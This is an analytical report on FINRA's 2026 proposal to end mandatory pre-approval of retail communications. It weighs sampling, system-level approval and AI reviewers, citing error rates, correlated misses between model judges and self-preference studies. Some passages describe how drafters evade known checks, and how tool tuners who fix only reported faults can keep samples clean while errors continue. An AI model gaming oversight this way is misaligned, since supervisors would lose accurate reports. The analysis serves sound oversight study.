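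The principal who skims everything catches 15 of the 150 faulty drafts, and 135 go out. The principal who reads a sample of 30 will on average get 1.5 faulty drafts and catch 1.2 of them, so about 149 go out. If the firm corrects only the drafts in which the principal finds a fault, skimming stops more faulty drafts as long as it catches more than 0.8% of them.

The sample has a 71% chance of revealing at least one fault. If all 150 faults come from one error in the tool's instructions, and the firm holds the batch and repairs the tool as soon as the principal finds one, it stops all 150 on 71% of such days. It therefore stops an average of about 106 a day, seven times as many as it would by skimming the drafts and correcting faults individually. On these assumptions, sampling still stops more faulty drafts than skimming if only about 46 of the 150 share one cause that the firm can fix.

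But a principal who skims could also recognize a shared cause. If the principal had an independent 10% chance of noticing the fault in each of the 150 faulty drafts, they would almost certainly notice at least one, and the firm could then repair the tool. Skimming would then be better even for shared faults. Sampling is better only when a quick look cannot reveal the shared fault, as with an outdated fee that the principal has to check against the prospectus. A sensitivity of 10% could well mean that the principal nearly always notices a few obvious kinds of fault and never notices the others.

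A firm could divide the principal's day between sampling and skimming, or have software do the skimming. If most faults are independent of one another, neither method protects investors well.

### How many bad messages go out first

The most serious objection to sampling after use is that investors may be harmed before anyone finds the fault. If a firm reads a random 1% of its messages, and its reviewers catch 80% of the faults they see, each faulty message has a 0.8% chance of being caught. On average, the first one caught will be the 125th faulty message sent. In general, the average is 1/(fs), where f is the fraction of messages read and s is the fraction of faults that reviewers catch in the messages they read.

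The fault rate does not appear in this formula. A tool that makes more mistakes gets caught sooner, but on average it will have sent the same number of bad messages by then. If the firm that reviewed 0.26% of its e-mails had chosen them at random, and its reviewers had recognized 80% of the problem messages they read, the first one they caught would have been, on average, the 481st sent. The damage a fault does before discovery therefore depends on the percentage of messages read, not the number. A large firm could read enough messages to estimate its fault rate precisely and still send hundreds of copies of the same fault before catching one.

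The firm can reduce the damage by reading more messages when a new fault is most likely. After it changes the tool's instructions, model or data source, it might read 60% of the first few hundred messages and then return to 1%. If reviewers recognize 80% of the bad messages they read, they would catch a fault introduced by the change after about two bad messages on average. The firm could also send a mailing to a small group of clients, review a sample, and release the rest only if the sample is clean. These checks work best for faults that appear at once and help less if, for example, a fee changes months later and nobody updates the tool.

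Sampling messages before release lets a firm correct the faults it finds before they reach recipients, but it causes a delay. A firm could probably hold a weekly market note for a day, but might not be able to hold a more urgent message.

### When drafters know what the firm checks

People who know which messages the firm checks can put doubtful claims elsewhere. A representative who knows the keyword list can write "you can't lose" instead of "guaranteed". If the firm samples promotions heavily and educational material hardly at all, a representative may describe a promotion as educational.

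Random selection is harder to evade if every message can be selected and the firm draws the sample after the drafter has finished. The firm can publish the percentage it samples without revealing which messages it will read. It should also sample messages labeled low-risk, partly to find out whether drafters are mislabeling their work.

A small sample may still not deter much. If a representative has a 0.8% chance of being caught for one exaggerated note, the penalty has to be more than 124 times the gain for the expected loss to exceed the expected gain. Sampling deters habitual exaggeration more strongly, because someone who sends 100 such notes has a 55% chance of being caught at least once. When the firm catches someone, it can also read everything else that person sent.

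The people who adjust an AI tool know what the firm samples. If they correct only the kinds of fault that reviewers report, samples may keep coming back clean while the tool continues to make the mistakes that reviewers miss. Planting other kinds of fault in the sample would reveal this.

### Machine scores on everything, human checks on a few

Software can examine every message, so it may find rare faults that a sample would miss. It will also make mistakes, and the firm needs to know how many. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a way to combine machine predictions for a large number of items with human judgments on a few. Applied to communications, the estimate would be

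fault rate = share of messages the AI reviewer flags + average of (human verdict − AI verdict),

where a verdict is 1 for a faulty message and 0 for a compliant one. The firm calculates the second term from a random sample that both people and the AI reviewer have judged.

Suppose the AI reviewer flags 6% of 10,000 messages. People check 300 others from the same source and find 15 faulty. The AI reviewer missed one of the 15 and wrongly flagged four compliant messages. The correction is (1 − 4)/300, or −1%, so the estimated fault rate is 5%. The 95% confidence interval is

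estimate ± 1.96 √(v/n + w/N),

where v is the variance of the differences between the human and AI verdicts, n is the 300 messages people checked, w is the variance of the AI verdicts, and N is the other 10,000. This gives about 3.5% to 6.5%. The 300 human verdicts alone would give 2.5% to 7.5%, and people would have to check about 780 messages to make that interval as narrow as the combined one.

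The AI reviewer can be biased. If it flags too many messages, the formula subtracts the excess found in the human sample. But a poor AI reviewer can make the estimate less precise. If it had missed three of the 15 faulty messages and wrongly flagged 12 compliant ones, the margin of error would be 2.6 percentage points, compared with 2.5 from the human verdicts alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by adjusting the weight given to the predictions. In the version used in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), every machine prediction is multiplied by a factor λ, and setting λ to zero removes the predictions from the estimate. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ.

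The method saves more human work when the two sets of verdicts are more closely correlated. If the AI reviewer has scored far more messages than people have checked, a correlation of ρ reduces the human checks needed by up to ρ², so a correlation of 0.7 can save about half. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that when a model judges another model at least as accurate as itself, no method of this kind can save more than half of the human checks. In the paper's experiments, larger savings were rare and occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones. A firm that uses the same model to draft and review messages will probably save no more than half of its human checks.

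A high rate of agreement with human reviewers does not guarantee that an AI reviewer is useful. For example, if 5% of messages are faulty, an AI reviewer that never flags anything agrees with perfect human reviewers 95% of the time. Its verdicts don't help identify the faulty messages, so it saves no human work.

A firm might save more by asking people to check the messages that the AI reviewer is least sure about. Averaging the results would give a biased estimate, because those messages are not typical. *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by giving each finding more weight the less likely the message was to be selected. The method also updates the model after each human verdict and gives every unchecked item some chance of selection. On eight datasets, it was more efficient than an earlier method of the same kind in the vast majority of settings, but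 comparisons with simpler methods, including plain random sampling, showed that the extra complexity sometimes reduced precision. A plain random sample is also much easier for a compliance department to explain to an examiner.

All of these methods assume the human verdict is correct. If reviewers catch only 60% of faults and raise no false alarms, an estimated fault rate of 3% means a true rate of 5%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) measures an AI judge's error rates on a small human-labeled set and builds them into the statistical test. A firm could use planted faults to make a similar correction for its human reviewers.

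The usual formula is also unreliable when faults are very rare. If people check 300 messages and agree with the AI reviewer on every one, the variance of the differences between their judgments and the AI's is zero, which makes the confidence interval too narrow. By the 3/n rule, the AI reviewer could still be wrong about up to 1% of messages.

Prediction-powered inference estimates how many messages are faulty but does not stop them from going out. To do that, the firm has to act on the AI reviewer's flags. If the reviewer flags 6% of 3,000 drafts, the principal has 180 to read, which is six days' work at 12 minutes each. The firm would need a more selective AI reviewer, more principals or a way to correct the clearest faults automatically. It would also have to keep some human time for random checks of the drafts that the AI reviewer passed.

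### Would FINRA accept a documented sample?

Matt Collins, who generally supports the proposal, pointed out in a comment letter to FINRA that a firm can keep every communication without reviewing it. Collins asked whether a firm must review every item to decide how risky it is when one person produces a large volume of podcasts, videos or AI-generated content, or whether it may rely on a documented sampling method. If it may sample, Collins asked what FINRA would consider when judging whether the method was adequate. The letter also requested worked examples and examination scenarios along with any final rule.

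FINRA has said since 2007 that firms may sample correspondence, but the amount must be reasonable. The proposal would give firms similar freedom with retail communications without explaining how FINRA would judge a sample. A firm could therefore learn that its sample was too small only after relying on it, as Wilson-Davis did with its sample of 100 e-mails.

Sampling partly addresses Collins's worry about having to read everything in order to classify it. The firm can sort items by features software can detect, such as product, author and channel, and then read a random sample from each group to check the sorting. If principals find recommendations in the group that supposedly has none, the firm can move that kind of item into a stricter category. The firm would still miss some misclassified items, but it could estimate how many.

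The standard for an adequate sampling method could be what it can detect. For each category, the firm would set the highest fault rate it would tolerate, measure its reviewers' sensitivity, and calculate the sample it needed. To show with 95% confidence that no more than 2% of a month's fund promotions were faulty, using reviewers who catch 60% of faults, it would have to read 249 random promotions and find no faults. At 12 minutes each, this would take a principal just over eight days. With a 5% tolerance for minor technical faults, the firm would need to read only 99 promotions. It would also specify in advance how it would respond to a fault, including when it would stop using the tool. An examiner could check the calculation and then reread part of the sample to test the reviewers.

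FINRA might be reluctant to endorse such figures. Its content standards allow no misleading communications, so a published tolerance of 2% could look like permission to send 200 misleading messages in every 10,000. But any firm that samples accepts that some faults will go undetected, and a requirement to review a "reasonable" amount only leaves the tolerated rate unstated.

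## Approving the system instead of the message

Sampling messages shows a firm how often its drafting tool makes mistakes, but only after the tool has written the messages. Under system-level approval, a principal instead tests and approves the tool before anyone uses it. How much the principal can know in advance depends on how freely the tool writes.

### Templates, approved passages and free text

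The most restricted tool is a template with blanks, such as "The fund returned [X]% in the year to [date], after charges of [Y]%." The principal can read every fixed word and judge whether the sentence is balanced. The firm can also control the blanks, for example by having software reject any charge that differs from the one in the prospectus. The finished message can still be wrong or misleading. If the database holds last year's return, every copy is wrong. A template written for an ordinary stock fund may omit the main risk of a fund that borrows to multiply its returns. If representatives can choose the date, they can pick the year in which the fund did best.

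A tool that assembles text from approved passages has more freedom. Suppose a note has six parts and the principal has approved five versions of each. The principal has read 30 passages, but the tool can combine them into 15,625 (5^6) different notes. A passage about strong returns may be fair beside one about the risk of loss but misleading beside one about the fund's steadiness. Nobody can read every combination, but there are only 375 pairs of passages from different parts. At 12 minutes each, one principal could check them all in 12.5 days, and the firm could program the tool never to use a misleading pair. This check would still miss a note that misleads only when three passages appear together, or a sound note sent to the wrong client.

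With free generation, the principal can't read the text in advance because it doesn't exist yet. The principal can approve the instructions, the model version and the data source, and can use test output to estimate how often the tool makes the errors the tests cover. The tool can still produce text that contains a made-up figure, leaves out a risk or doesn't fit the request.

*LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale* (Liu, Haque and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Amazon that writes search advertisements without templates. The old template, "Come Find Your Favorite" followed by the shopper's search term, worked for almost any product. When a basic model was given the term "Stanley Cup", it wrote about ice hockey, although shoppers were looking for a popular water bottle. The new system looks up matching products before it writes. People reviewed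 150,000 of its advertisements and accepted 97%. They rejected about 580, or 0.4%, for exaggerated claims. These advertisements were very short and about ordinary shopping, whereas a model writing a fund recommendation has many more chances to mislead.

### Gupta's four controls

Sarthak Gupta, the model-risk practitioner who wrote to FINRA about control over the system, accepts that reviewing a person's draft is a reasonable control. But when a model drafts ten thousand messages, the letter calls reviewing any one of them "theater". Gupta would have firms supervise the model with four controls:

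- Before deployment, the firm tests whether the tool makes prohibited claims, misrepresents performance or omits risks, and documents the results.
- Once the tool is in use, the firm monitors its output for the same faults and sets thresholds that trigger escalation.
- People review the messages with the most serious potential consequences, such as performance claims and promotions of complex or leveraged products, and the firm samples the rest.
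- Someone independent of the desk that uses the tool challenges it, and the firm keeps records that let an examiner assess the controls.

"Theater" is too strong a word. A principal who finds a fault in one draft with a cause common to many can stop thousands of others, if the firm lets the principal halt the tool. Gupta's plan also still requires a good deal of reading. If 300 of a firm's 3,000 daily drafts recommend a fund or quote its performance, ten principals would need a day to read those 300. Reading all 3,000 would take 100 principals, but many firms do not have even ten.

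### What the banking guidance covers

Gupta argues that firms need not invent this discipline, because banks already practice it as model risk management. A bank that uses a statistical model to decide who gets a loan tests the model, records its weaknesses and watches how it performs. The letter cites SR 26-2, which three US bank regulators issued on April 17, 2026. This guidance, published by the Federal Reserve as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance.

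SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI models from its scope, describing them in a footnote as "novel and rapidly evolving." The OCC, which regulates national banks and jointly issued the guidance, repeats the exclusion in its own announcement. The agencies plan to ask the public for information on such models, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). Gupta's letter does not mention the exclusion.

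The guidance also excludes simple rule-based software from its definition of a model. It therefore covers neither a mail-merge template nor a language model that writes freely, though it would cover a conventional statistical model that a bank used to score messages for risk. It is meant for banks, mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it. So a broker-dealer cannot cite SR 26-2 as an established standard for AI-written communications.

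Gupta could reply that the principles are useful beyond their formal scope. The guidance tells banks to work out suitable controls for the tools it excludes. Its idea of "effective challenge" also applies well to approving communications. A challenger needs the expertise to criticize a model, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing to get it changed, and a principal needs much the same for their approval to be meaningful. The guidance also tells banks to consider whether several models rely on the same data or assumptions, since one error could then affect them all.

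Outcomes analysis, the guidance's term for comparing a model's output with what later happened, works poorly for AI-generated communications. A bank can check predicted loan defaults against actual ones, but no later event reveals whether a market note was misleading, because investors can make or lose money whether or not the note was fair. Someone has to judge the text, so the firm's validation of the tool is only as reliable as that judgment.

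Gupta's summary also makes the guidance sound stricter than it is. The letter says the guidance codifies independent validation before deployment. Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, validation generally comes before first use, but a bank with an urgent business need may use a model first, with extra care. A sales department could claim such a need for almost any campaign.

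### What FINRA expects of firms in 2026

FINRA's own publications are a better source for the standard. Its 2026 oversight report, released in December 2025, has a new section on generative AI, which is also on the web as *GenAI*. The section suggests that firms set up a framework for supervision, governance or model risk management, and that both business and technology experts review proposed uses. It also recommends robust testing of a tool's accuracy, reliability, integrity and handling of privacy.

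After deployment, firms may want to monitor and log prompts and outputs, record which model version they used and when, and have people check regularly for errors and bias. For AI agents, FINRA adds that firms should consider how to limit what an agent can do, track its actions and decide where a person must step in. Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) calls the advice on monitoring significantly more specific than the previous year's. The law firm suggests testing before deployment and again as models and uses change.

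Records of which model version wrote each message could be particularly useful. If a firm discovers on Friday that Tuesday's model update dropped a risk warning, it can find every message the new version wrote without having to search all its messages.

FINRA suggests that firms consider most of this, but it requires them to have a reasonably designed supervisory system. It does not specify how accurate a tool must be, how many outputs to test, or how large a change requires a new test. A firm could follow every suggestion and still approve a tool that omits the main risk from one note in 50.

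### How accurate are AI reviewers?

A firm can also have an AI reviewer check each message after the drafting tool writes it. Unlike a principal, the reviewer can read 3,000 drafts a day. The firm needs to know what share of faulty drafts the reviewer misses and what share of sound drafts it wrongly flags.

The test closest to a broker-dealer's needs comes from the bank Capital One. In *A Multi-Stage Workflow for the Review of Marketing Content*, Purpura, Chen and Shinde (2026) built a two-step reviewer. One model picks the 50 requirements most relevant to a draft from a list of 460, and a second checks the draft against each. The first step found 89% of the relevant requirements, so the reviewer never checked the other 11%. In the second step, the most accurate model caught 74% of violations, but the published figures imply that it also wrongly flagged about 41% of the compliant cases, which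 made up half the test. If errors in the two steps are unrelated, the whole system would catch about 66% of violations. The models were very small, and Purpura and colleagues expect larger ones to do better. The violations were also synthetic, since another model had written them into the drafts.

A model's size alone may not make it a good reviewer. *FinGuard* (Dou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on Chinese financial rules. On chatbot answers, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had an F1 score of 64 out of 100, while a much smaller specialist model scored 85. F1 combines the share of violations caught with the share of flags that are correct, so the same score can reflect different mixes of missed violations and false flags. A reviewer could score 64 by catching 64% of violations with 64% of its flags correct, or by catching 90% with only half its flags correct.

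The specialist caught 52 of 100 questions that violated policies from unfamiliar sources (an F1 score of 68). After further training on those policies, it caught 88. Because all 100 questions were violations, the test could not measure false alarms.

*Evaluating LLM-Generated Legal Explanations for Regulatory Compliance in Social Media Influencer Marketing* (Gui, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2025) tested whether small models could tell advertisements from ordinary Instagram posts after labels such as "#ad" were removed. The best model missed about 7% of the advertisements and wrongly flagged about 14% of the other posts. Giving a model the full advertising code didn't reliably help. It made one model's flags more accurate but caused it to miss more advertisements.

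An AI reviewer can also raise far too many false alarms. In *PROBE* (2026), an AI judge decided whether other AI systems had broken written policies in 207 cases. It missed 4 of 42 violations but wrongly flagged 121 of the other 165 cases. Two people who judged the cases separately disagreed on just one.

The table compares these error rates with those of the people who checked Amazon's advertisements. Except for the *PROBE* figures and the share of marketing violations missed, the figures are calculated from other published results.

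| What the reviewer checked | Reviewer | Missed | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing with added violations | Small specialist model | 26% | 41% |
| Instagram posts, for advertising | Small general model | 7% | 14% |
| AI systems' compliance with policies | AI judge | 10% | 73% |
| Questions violating unfamiliar financial policies | Small specialist model | 48%, or 12% after training | Not tested |
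| AI-written shopping advertisements | People | About 60% | About 1% |

The figures for people come from a second check of a sample of their decisions. It found that 3% of the advertisements they accepted should have been rejected, and that 71% of the ones they rejected were rejected correctly. Since they accepted 97% of the advertisements, the wrong acceptances outnumbered the correct rejections. Liu and colleagues cite the overall error rate of 3.71% as evidence that the human reviews were trustworthy, but that rate is low mainly because most of the advertisements were fine. They also report that their AI reviewer agreed with people 89.57% of the time, but on a set with the same 97% acceptance rate, a program that accepted everything would have agreed 97% of the time.

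The tasks differ too much for the table to show whether people or models are better. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) compares them directly on content moderation in two policy areas, with experts setting the correct answers. A majority vote of three models came within 0.6 F1 points of one trained human reviewer in one area and within 1.8 in the other. A majority vote of three people beat that reviewer by 2.7 and 3.4 points. On this evidence, a few good models voting together can nearly match one trained person, but not several people voting together.

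The strongest current models would probably beat most of the small models in the table, though their accuracy may still depend on the kind of fault. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested leading models as reviewers of scientific papers. For most of them, fewer than 10% of the flags they raised on clean papers were clearly false. But 30% of their flags about mathematics in astrophysics papers were false, as were 67% of those in machine learning papers. A firm should therefore test separately how well its AI reviewer checks performance calculations.

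False alarms also take up a principal's time. If 150 of 3,000 drafts are faulty, a reviewer with the Instagram error rates would flag about 140 of the faulty drafts and 400 sound ones. One principal would need 18 days to read them all. A higher threshold for flagging would reduce the work but let more faults through.

### Two checks that miss the same faults

A second reviewer helps only by catching faulty drafts that the first one misses. If each misses 10% of faulty drafts and their misses are independent, only 1% will get past both. If they miss exactly the same drafts, 10% will still get through.

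Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for cases in between. If the checks miss shares m₁ and m₂, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then

share missed by both = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

When both shares are 10%, this is 1% + 9% × ρ.

| Correlation between misses | Missed by both | Faulty drafts released per 1,000 |
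|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 10 |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 33 |
| 0.39 | 4.5% | 45 |
| 1 (the same misses) | 10% | 100 |

The middle values are realistic for language models. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.25 between the written verdicts of pairs of models that judged the same false claims. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports an average of 0.39 among nine models from seven families. Kohli's models judged whether one sentence followed from another, a task that resembles checking a claim against a prospectus. At a correlation of 0.39, a second reviewer catches more than half of the faulty drafts that the first one misses, but lets through four and a half times as many as an independent reviewer would.

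Adding more models to a panel of judges soon stops helping. Kohli calculated how many independent votes a panel counts as with the formula k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), where k is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation between them. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 count as about 2.2 independent votes. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong. By the same measure, human annotators counted as 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset.

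Models fail on the same items and often give the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar errors. Better models will miss fewer faults, but adding a second model may help less than the first one's record suggests.

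Choosing a reviewer from a different company may help only slightly. When Gorbett and colleagues examined the models' internal activity instead of their written answers, pairs from different families had a lower correlation than pairs from the same family (0.26 compared with 0.36). But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different families (8.9% compared with 9.8%), and with another method of reading the activity it was higher (8.9% compared with 8.4%). Each model's error rate mattered at least as much as how much their errors differed, so a firm should not accept a much less accurate reviewer just because it comes from another company.

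Some results for panels are better. In the content moderation study, a vote of three models caught more violations and raised fewer false alarms than a single model. A firm should measure how much its own reviewers overlap in what they miss by giving them the same planted faults and counting those that all of them miss. It can probably reduce the overlap more by giving the second check different information. Two models that read the same outdated fee table will both approve the old fee, while a simple program that looks up the fee in the current prospectus will catch the error.

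A firm can detect some errors without any human verdicts. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, and a model that accepted both had to be wrong about one. A firm could ask its AI reviewer whether a note discloses the fund's charges, and separately whether it omits them. Two yeses would reveal an error. But if the note does disclose the charges, a reviewer that answered no and then yes would be wrong both times and still pass the test.

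### Do models favor their own writing?

A reviewer built on the same model as the drafting tool might also prefer the tool's style. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every AI judge of medical answers ranked its own answer more favorably than outside judges did. Telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced this bias by about 8%, though the researchers had expected it to grow. Hiding authorship would therefore do little to prevent the bias, which was presumably a response to the text itself.

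*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) suggests caution in interpreting apparent self-preference, because a judge that can't tell which of two answers is better may pick its own for reasons unrelated to authorship. To test this, the researchers replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and measured how often the judge still preferred the wrong answer. In replications of four earlier studies, this uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference.

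Models probably do favor their own output in some settings, but less than early studies suggested. These experiments also asked judges to compare or rank answers, while a compliance reviewer passes or fails one draft, so the results may not carry over. The better-supported reason for a broker-dealer to avoid using the same model for drafting and review is that the model is likely to repeat its own mistakes.

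### Arroyave's case for supervising the AI reviewer

Jaime Arroyave, a consultant who spent several years running compliance technology at a broker-dealer, wrote to FINRA strongly supporting risk-based supervision. But Arroyave objects that FINRA's notice mainly covers using AI to write communications and only briefly covers using it to review them. Once a firm uses AI to review or approve messages, Arroyave argues, the AI is part of the firm's supervisory controls and needs controls of its own. Without them, the AI may fail "quietly" while the firm satisfies the rule on paper.

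Arroyave asks for documented validation of the AI reviewer, oversight of its prompts, and a record of which model version evaluated each message. The firm should also monitor the reviewer for changes in behavior, wrongly flagged messages, and missed violations, set thresholds for passing a message to a person, and name someone who is accountable. The error rates above support these controls. People will soon learn to ignore an AI reviewer that flags 73% of sound messages, and one that misses half of the violations of a new policy will produce falsely reassuring reports. FINRA's oversight report already mentions version tracking and regular checks, but Arroyave wants explicit guidance for AI used to supervise.

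The letter also points out that AI cannot review messages the firm never captured. Firms depend on outside vendors to collect messages from each new platform, and a change to the platform can interrupt collection. An AI reviewer could make no errors on the messages it receives and still miss a representative promoting a fund on an app the firm does not archive.

Arroyave's most debatable claim is that current AI cannot reliably evaluate slang, sarcasm, dialect or traders' idioms, and that such text should go to a qualified person by default. The letter's examples include "we killed that trade" and a reference to "Nostradamus like insight".

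None of these studies tested traders' slang, but several tested text whose meaning depends on context. Gui and colleagues found that F1 scores fell by more than ten points on ambiguous Instagram posts. Dou and colleagues report that their specialist model scored 96 on data security questions, where the rules are fairly clear, and 82 on corruption questions, where it had to judge intent. In *Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites* (2026), a model disagreed with human reviewers partly because it read privacy policies literally, which made it sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient. The model also exposed four errors by the reviewers.

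This evidence suggests that models are less reliable when meaning depends on context, but it does not show that they cannot judge idiom. A current model will usually classify "killed" as figurative. It may fail to distinguish whether the trader made a large profit or canceled the order, but a person would also need the rest of the conversation to do that. Gui's experts were themselves uncertain about roughly 10% of the posts they labeled.

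Sending ambiguous messages to people also depends on the AI reviewer recognizing the ambiguity, and it won't escalate a phrase it confidently misreads. The firm could instead select messages for human review without relying on the AI's interpretation, for example by sending a person a share of all chat messages from trading desks. It could also plant slang versions of known faults to see which ones the AI reviewer misses. Much of this language occurs in chats and e-mails to a few clients, which no principal has to approve in advance, so the weakness matters more for surveillance than for fund advertisements.

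### Faults that the tests don't cover

A test suite only checks for faults that somebody thought of. Suppose a firm tests its drafting tool for invented performance figures, omitted charges and promises of returns, and finds none in 300 outputs. If its reviewers recognize these faults, the firm can be fairly confident that each occurs in fewer than 1% of outputs. At 3,000 drafts a day, each fault could still appear in up to 30 of them. The firm also learns nothing about faults it didn't test for, such as describing a fund that restricts withdrawals as easy to sell.

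The approved system also changes. A vendor updates the model, an employee rewrites the instructions, or the firm starts selling a new product. Such changes can matter a lot. Dou's specialist model caught only 52 of 100 violations when the policies were new to it. Liu and colleagues found that marketing priorities and policies also shifted, so they had a stronger model compare the AI reviewer's verdicts with people's and suggest new instructions. They still wanted an expert to check the changes before full use. A firm using this method would have to make sure it was not training the AI reviewer to miss the same violations its human reviewers miss.

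Retesting is quick when software can score the results, but people take much longer. Reading 300 new outputs after each model update takes a principal ten working days, which is about half of every month if updates are monthly. The firm could ask the vendor to keep the old version available for longer, but it would then miss improvements, including fixes for known faults.

A principal who approves individual messages also looks mainly for familiar faults, so this objection applies to both methods. But a person reading a draft may notice an absurdity that an automated test would miss because its designers didn't specify it. People who monitor a random sample of live output also have some chance of noticing new faults, though after a delay.

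The firm can limit the problem by approving the tool only for a stated model version, set of instructions, data source and list of products. A change to any of these would suspend the approval until the firm repeated the relevant tests. If the firm started selling a new kind of fund, for example, a principal would approve each promotion for it until the firm had tested the tool on that product.

Some changes happen outside the system. A template that calls a fund "steady" may be fair when the principal approves it but misleading after the fund loses a fifth of its value. A firm would need to give its approvals an expiry date and suspend them early when a fund's price or risks change sharply.

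## The case for ending mandatory pre-approval, premise by premise

FINRA's proposal in Regulatory Notice 26-14, published on July 9, 2026, would let each firm decide which retail communications to approve in advance. A firm could keep approving all of them, or approve only some categories and supervise the rest by sampling, testing its AI tools or checking messages later. It would have to write its choice into procedures reasonably designed to make retail communications meet the content standards.

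Firms that do not review everything before first use would also have to train staff in the procedures, document the training, and carry out surveillance and follow-up to check that staff comply. They would have to keep evidence of these steps and show it to FINRA on request. Firms already supervise institutional communications in much the same way. The main addition for retail material is a list of eight risk factors to consider.

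### What would change and what would stay

The proposal would delete the exceptions for posts on interactive forums and for material that doesn't promote anything, since firms would decide whether to pre-approve those items as they would any others. A firm would no longer have to work out whether a social media post is static or interactive, but it could not assume that a live reply to a customer is exempt.

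The content standards would not change, and firms would remain responsible for everything they send. A principal or a supervisory analyst, who holds a separate qualification for research, would still have to review each retail research report before its first use.

FINRA also intends to keep the requirement that a principal approve a communication before the firm files it. Firms generally have to file fund promotions within 10 business days of first use, and a principal must currently approve them before use or filing, whichever comes first. If only the requirement to approve before filing remained, a principal would still have to approve every fund promotion, but could do so up to 10 business days after investors first saw it. The firm would save almost none of the principal's time on these promotions and could lose the chance to stop a bad one. FINRA does not discuss this result in the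 notice, though a firm could avoid it by choosing to keep approval before use.

FINRA would delete the specific duties to have a reasonable basis for a recommendation and to disclose certain conflicts of interest, and rely on the general content standards instead. It would also ban presenting past recommendations in an unfair or unbalanced way.

FINRA would make one rule stricter. New firms must file widely disseminated material in advance for a year, and that year would start at the firm's first filing instead of the date it joined. From 2023 to 2025, new firms made their first filing an average of 111 business days after joining, so more than 40% of the year had passed before FINRA reviewed any material.

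### After the comment period

The proposal moved quickly at first. In February 2026, FINRA (2026) listed changes to the communications rules as "under discussion", timetabled for the fourth quarter or later. By June it was drafting the notice. Comments closed on September 11, and it is unclear whether FINRA has since revised the proposal, dropped it or prepared a version for the SEC.

FINRA must file the change with the SEC, which publishes it for another round of comments and generally has up to 240 days from publication to decide whether to approve it. The SEC took about 230 days to decide on FINRA's last major change to Rule 2210, which allowed performance projections. If it took as long with a filing published in January 2027, it would decide around the end of August. Until a new rule takes effect, principals must keep approving retail communications.

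### Who supports the change

FINRA cites more than 20 letters from 2025 in which commenters, mostly brokerage firms and trade associations, raised concerns about Rule 2210. They asked for rules closer to those for investment advisers, updated guidance on new media, and faster, more consistent FINRA staff reviews. FINRA also reports hearing that mandatory principal approval does not fit with extensive use of AI to review or approve communications. That is a reason for change only if the AI reviews are reliable enough.

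SIFMA (2025), the securities industry trade body, argued in one of the letters that technology has shifted the workplace from physical offices to centralized electronic systems. It was writing about branch offices, but the same point helps the case for checking messages after they are sent, since a firm that captures every message in one system can search them all later. The American Securities Association, another trade body, applauded the proposal on the day comments closed, according to Targeted News Service.

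The clearest practical argument comes from Mannello, a principal who reviews advertisements at Osaic. *Sean Mannello Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14* argues that the current rule often requires the same level of review for items with very different levels of risk. A principal who spends less time on routine items could spend more on recommendations, performance figures, complex products and promotional claims. Collins also supports the idea but asks how firms should document it.

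The International Council for Derivative Trading, which issues professional credentials, also supports the change but thinks one of the eight factors is unworkable as drafted. It wants firms to record who validated each machine-written communication.

### The five premises

FINRA's proposal depends on five premises, though FINRA does not present them as a formal argument. The table lists the support FINRA gives for each in its notice.

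| Premise | Support in the notice |
|---|---|
| 1. Principals do not have time to review the volume | No count of AI-written items, only a reference to their "potential speed and volume" |
| 2. Hurried approval protects investors little | None |
| 3. Firms can judge risk by category, without reading each item | Staff experience, and non-compliance rates for a few kinds of filing |
| 4. Training and later checks protect investors about as well | None beyond FINRA's expectation |
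| 5. Unchanged liability keeps firms careful | None beyond FINRA's expectation |

If principals are overloaded, that is a reason to change the rule in some way. To justify letting firms choose whether to pre-approve communications, FINRA must also show that the categories predict risk, that later checks work, and that liability deters violations.

### Premise 1: Principals do not have time for the volume

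This is certainly true of a firm that generates 3,000 promotions a day and employs one principal, but it is much harder to show that many firms are in this position. The number of communications that firms filed with FINRA fell in 2025, and half of the firms with required filings made eight or fewer over three years.

FINRA expects its proposal to save time particularly for firms that produce large volumes of communications. That would justify relief for those firms, perhaps above a certain number of items a month, but FINRA proposes the same relief for a firm that publishes one brochure a year. FINRA could answer that a threshold would be arbitrary and that the small firm can keep its present procedures. But relief for the small firm still needs another justification, because its principal has time to read the brochure.

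### Premise 2: Hurried approval protects little

The support for this claim comes mainly from the mortgage companies and the health insurer whose staff signed documents in seconds, and from experiments in which unhurried reviewers still missed most of the subtle errors. FINRA does not make the claim. It writes that firms' review of retail communications plays a "vital role in investor protection", and no one can tell from its data how many faults principals catch.

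Together these are good evidence that a seven-second approval achieves little. They are weaker evidence about approvals that take three or four minutes, which may be more typical of a busy firm, because nobody has measured how a principal's accuracy changes with the time spent on each item. Even hurried approval may deter some exaggeration if drafters cannot tell which items the principal will read closely.

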